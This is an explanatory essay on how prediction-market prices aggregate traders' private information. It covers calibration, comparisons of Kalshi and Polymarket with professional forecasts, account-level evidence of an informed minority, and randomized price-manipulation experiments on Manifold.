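The closest comparison with people is the experiment by Choo and colleagues, where participants also saw everyone's label except their own. The correct security had the highest price in 29 of 35 markets. This looks much better than the AI agents' record in the very hard structure, but the task was easier for people in several ways. They had four Arrow securities instead of one contract on "exactly two", could trade continuously for five minutes, and had played at least five rounds before these markets.

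Each piece of information also went to four people, so if one missed an inference, another could still make it and trade on it. Each AI agent was the only one with its particular combination of signals, so a single mistake could stop the information from reaching the price. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people reason more deeply than AI agents. Only 24% of participants reliably found the answer, but a few such people may have been enough for the human markets to succeed.

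## How should accurate prices in real markets be interpreted?

Researchers can't calculate the pooled posterior outside the laboratory, so they compare prices with outcomes instead. Prices are calibrated if events priced at 0.40 happen 40% of the time, events priced at 0.70 happen 70% of the time, and so on. Some real markets come close. On Manifold, a site with thousands of user-created markets, events priced near 0.40 have happened about 40% of the time, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

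### What calibration leaves out

A price can be calibrated and still reflect almost none of what traders know. In the ten-trader market, A is true half the time, so a price fixed at the base rate of 0.50 is perfectly calibrated whatever the signals are. The table compares this fixed price with prices formed in three other ways. The last column shows the average squared difference between the price and the payoff, where lower is better.

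| Price | Example | How often A is true at that price | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 |
| One trader's belief | 0.60 | 60% | 0.240 |
| Average of the ten beliefs | 0.54 | 83.5% | 0.231 |
| Pooled posterior | 0.835 | 83.5% | 0.174 |

A price that equals one trader's belief is calibrated, even though it reflects only one of the ten signals. The average belief is a more accurate forecast than this price, despite being badly calibrated.

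Squared error is lower on average when prices reflect more information, but a researcher who sees only prices and outcomes doesn't know how low it could go. She might measure an error of 0.240 without knowing that the traders' combined evidence would allow 0.174. Page and Siemroth found that prices in laboratory markets reflected less than half of private information, which gives some reason to suspect a similar gap in real markets.

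Someone with her own evidence can't tell from a price's track record whether the price already reflects that evidence, but the right estimate depends on whether it does. Suppose a calibrated price is 0.60, and she has a signal for A that is right 60% of the time. If the price reflects only one other trader's signal, she should raise her estimate to 0.69. If it already reflects hers, she should stay at 0.60.

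Poorly calibrated prices can be more informative than accurate ones about how a market aggregates beliefs. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined over 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States. Prices were informative and became more accurate as markets neared closing, but cheap contracts won far less often than they needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones earned a small profit. Averaging beliefs would produce this pattern because it leaves prices too close to 1/2. The underreaction in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model would also produce it, but so would traders who enjoy betting on long shots.

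### Are markets better than professional forecasters?

A tougher test compares prices with the best available forecasts. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) does this for US economic releases and interest rate decisions since 2022. Kalshi's contracts pay $1 if a number exceeds a given level, and the differences between their prices give the prices of Arrow securities. In July 2025, for example, a contract that paid if the Federal Reserve's interest rate was above 4.00% after its December meeting cost $0.40, and one for a rate above 4.25% cost $0.22. The implied price of an Arrow security that paid if the rate was above 4.00% but not above 4.25% was therefore $0.18.

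The table shows the average size of the error, in percentage points, on the day of the release or decision. The benchmark is Bloomberg's survey of economists for the first three rows and interest rate futures for the last.

| | Benchmark | Mean of Kalshi's distribution | Median of Kalshi's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
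| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi did about as well as the professionals. Its median forecast was more accurate for overall inflation, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Kalshi's perfect record on interest rates is less impressive than it looks, because its advantage over futures came mainly from one meeting, in September 2024, when its traders correctly considered a half-point cut more likely than a quarter-point cut. Futures prices also reflect an average of the possible rates, so they miss slightly whenever the decision is uncertain. The mean of Kalshi's distribution missed by just as much as the futures did.

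Diercks and colleagues also tested whether the whole distribution was calibrated. Calibration was borderline for unemployment and overall inflation, because low values occurred slightly more often than prices implied. They attribute this to risk premiums, since people may overpay for contracts that pay out in bad times, when inflation or unemployment is high. Traders might also have been too pessimistic during these few years.

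A trader can match the professionals without any private information by copying a published forecast. Traders can also copy prices from other markets. During the 2024 US presidential election, Kalshi's price closely followed those of bookmakers and two other exchanges, Polymarket and Betfair. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* acknowledges that data from Kalshi alone cannot show whether its traders discovered the price or took it from elsewhere. In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine platforms during that election and attributed nearly 85% of the information in their shared price movements to Polymarket and Betfair. Some of the other platforms may therefore have been accurate mainly because their prices followed those two.

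### What could tell the explanations apart?

An accurate price that wasn't copied from elsewhere could have formed in at least four ways, and a record of prices and outcomes is consistent with all of them. Account-level trading records can help distinguish them, as can experiments in which researchers move prices at random.

| Explanation | What trades by account should show | What should follow a random trade |
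|---|---|---|
| Traders learn from the price | People change their estimates after others trade | Part of the move lasts if people take it for news |
| Independent errors cancel out | Many accounts contribute, and none is much better than the rest | The price returns as far as traders' wealth and caution allow |
| Wealth has moved to good forecasters | Past winners bet more and keep forecasting well | The price returns if the winners stake enough |
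| A few informed traders set the price | A small group moves the price towards the outcome | The price returns once one of them notices |

The explanations can also be true together. For instance, informed traders may have become rich by winning earlier bets and may also learn from each other.

### Do a few traders set the price?

Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Price formation in field prediction markets*, looked for informed traders on Almanis, a forecasting site with 2,770 users that paid out about $105,000 in prizes over a year and a half. They took the price at which a trader last stopped trading as an estimate of her belief. They call a trader price-sensitive if she reliably pushes the price back toward that estimate, for example by pushing it down when she left it at 0.60 and returns to find it at 0.70.

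Price-sensitive traders could be stubborn and wrong, so the researchers checked whether these traders' trades improved prices. They paired prices from markets where the event happened with prices from markets where it didn't, and measured how often the price was higher in the market where it happened. Price-sensitive traders' trades improved this ranking, and larger trades improved it more, while other traders' trades made it worse. The published paper adds that price-sensitive traders earned more, on average, than a theoretical minimum for informed traders.

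In their 2022 preprint, Bossaerts and colleagues report that the average market had about three price-sensitive traders, or 7.3% of everyone who traded in it. This probably understates how many people were informed, because the method needs at least three trades per person. Among people who traded that often, typically a third were price-sensitive. The price-sensitive traders were not a fixed group of experts, since even the person who was price-sensitive in the most markets (64) was not price-sensitive in 42 others.

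The ranking test is also easy to pass. In the earlier market with a thousand traders, prices of about 0.52 and 0.48 would rank events almost perfectly while reflecting almost none of the evidence. So the study shows that a minority moves prices in the right direction, but not that it moves them far enough.

The method can miss the traders who learn best. If Ann leaves the price at 0.60, later finds it at 0.69 and correctly infers that somebody else had a signal for A, she has no reason to push it back, so the method doesn't count her as price-sensitive. If the ten traders took turns and each traded once, the price would reach 0.835 and the method would identify no informed traders. Bossaerts and colleagues recognise that the method fails when prices are already good. In a second set of markets, on whether scientific experiments would replicate, prices were less informative in markets with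 more price-sensitive traders.

A much larger study from 2026, by Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors, reached a similar conclusion about Polymarket. His summary, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, describes data on 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits and were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards their eventual values. The other accounts did most of the trading but didn't improve accuracy, and their losses paid for the winners' profits.

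With this many accounts, some will win repeatedly by luck. But LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of the skilled accounts remained skilled outside the sample used to identify them. If luck explained the classification, the figure should have been much closer to 3%. Insiders don't seem to explain the result either. According to crypto.news, the researchers flagged 1,950 accounts that each opened shortly before one event and became inactive after it. Per dollar, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders did, but they were active in too few events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy.

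This is good evidence against the idea that Polymarket is accurate because a large crowd's errors cancel out, but weaker evidence that the crowd knows nothing. The owner of an account that keeps moving the price towards the outcome may have better evidence, or may be better at reading other people's trades. The intermediaries in the laboratory experiment with two separate markets had no clues of their own, but in account data they would look like an informed minority.

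An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several Polymarket accounts and several people may share one. Large accounts aren't necessarily informed. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers 3.1 million Polymarket accounts and finds that the top 1% were responsible for 79.2% of the money traded. Only three of the 100 accounts that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events.

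Partisan bias is one error that many traders might share, and account data from Kalshi are somewhat reassuring about it. During the 2024 election, traders from Republican and Democratic areas tended to bet in different directions, but this gap was smaller among people who traded more and disappeared among those with more than 100 trades.

A price can respond quickly to private information and still be too high on average. In February 2026, Kalshi had a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, members of the fraternity bet on what they had heard, and the price of "yes" fell from about 0.70 to 0.30. Bezos didn't attend. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) open *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, with this example. They find more informed trading in markets about a single person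 or company than in markets about the wider economy. But "yes" was also too expensive in the single-name markets, at every price level. Traders who posted standing offers in those markets won on 63.4% of contracts and made an average profit of 1.91 cents per contract, even after their losses to informed traders.

### What happens after a random trade?

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone in each of 817 Manifold markets. Their trades contained no information about the events, so any lasting difference in price between the groups must be an error.

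The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points. It was about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In markets still open after 60 days, it was 5.9. Earlier research had suggested that such effects vanish quickly. In Colin Camerer's 1998 study of racetrack betting, they were gone within about 20 minutes, though he cancelled his bets before the race and bettors may have agreed more about the horses.

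Manifold's currency could be donated to charity but not withdrawn, so traders may have had little reason to correct mistakes. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. This time they moved prices up or down by four points. The initial eight-point gap between the two groups shrank, perhaps faster than before, but hadn't disappeared after six days.

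Errors like these hardly affect a market's measured accuracy. A random error of five percentage points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the average squared error, far less than the differences in the table of four prices. Manifold's good calibration is therefore compatible with uninformative trades that distort prices for months.

### Did traders mistake the move for news?

The price change may have persisted because other traders saw the price rise, assumed that somebody knew something, and raised their own estimates, but it can also persist if nobody learns from the price. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of eleven equally rich traders with log utility, whose fixed beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1. After an outsider pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.55, it went only about 40% of the way back. The others bet against the move, but each stopped before risking too much of her wealth, and the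 outsider kept her securities. The real markets had gone 41% to 44% of the way back after 60 days. This match doesn't show that Manifold's traders weren't learning, because the simulated figure depends on how many traders there are and how much they disagree.

Differences between markets provide some evidence for each explanation.

- In markets that had traded during the previous day, prices went 51% of the way back within a week, compared with 19% in the others. With more traders than the median, the figure was 33%, compared with 17% with fewer. This is what we would expect if too few people were there to correct the price.
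- If the same question was on Metaculus, another forecasting site, prices went 47% of the way back, compared with 23% otherwise. Traders who can look up a second estimate have less need to learn from the price, so this fits the learning explanation.

The Metaculus result is significant only at the 10% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign these characteristics at random. Questions that appear on both sites may also attract people who bet on differences between the two, which would correct prices faster even if nobody learned from prices.

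If traders did take the moves for news, they weren't necessarily being irrational, because they couldn't tell a random trade from an informed one. Suppose that 60% of trades that raise a price from 0.50 to 0.55 reflect evidence that justifies the whole move, and the rest reflect no evidence. The right price after such a trade is 0.53, so 60% of the effect of a random trade should last. Roughly that much remained on Manifold after 60 days. It is doubtful that Manifold's traders deserve that much trust, given that most people's trades on Almanis made prices worse, but the two sites have different users.

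A further experiment could separate the explanations by announcing in half the markets that the trade had been random. If prices there returned much faster, traders in the other half must have been treating the move as news. If they didn't, the problem would be that too few people were willing to bet enough against it. Account records would also show whether the people who corrected the price were the ones who usually win.
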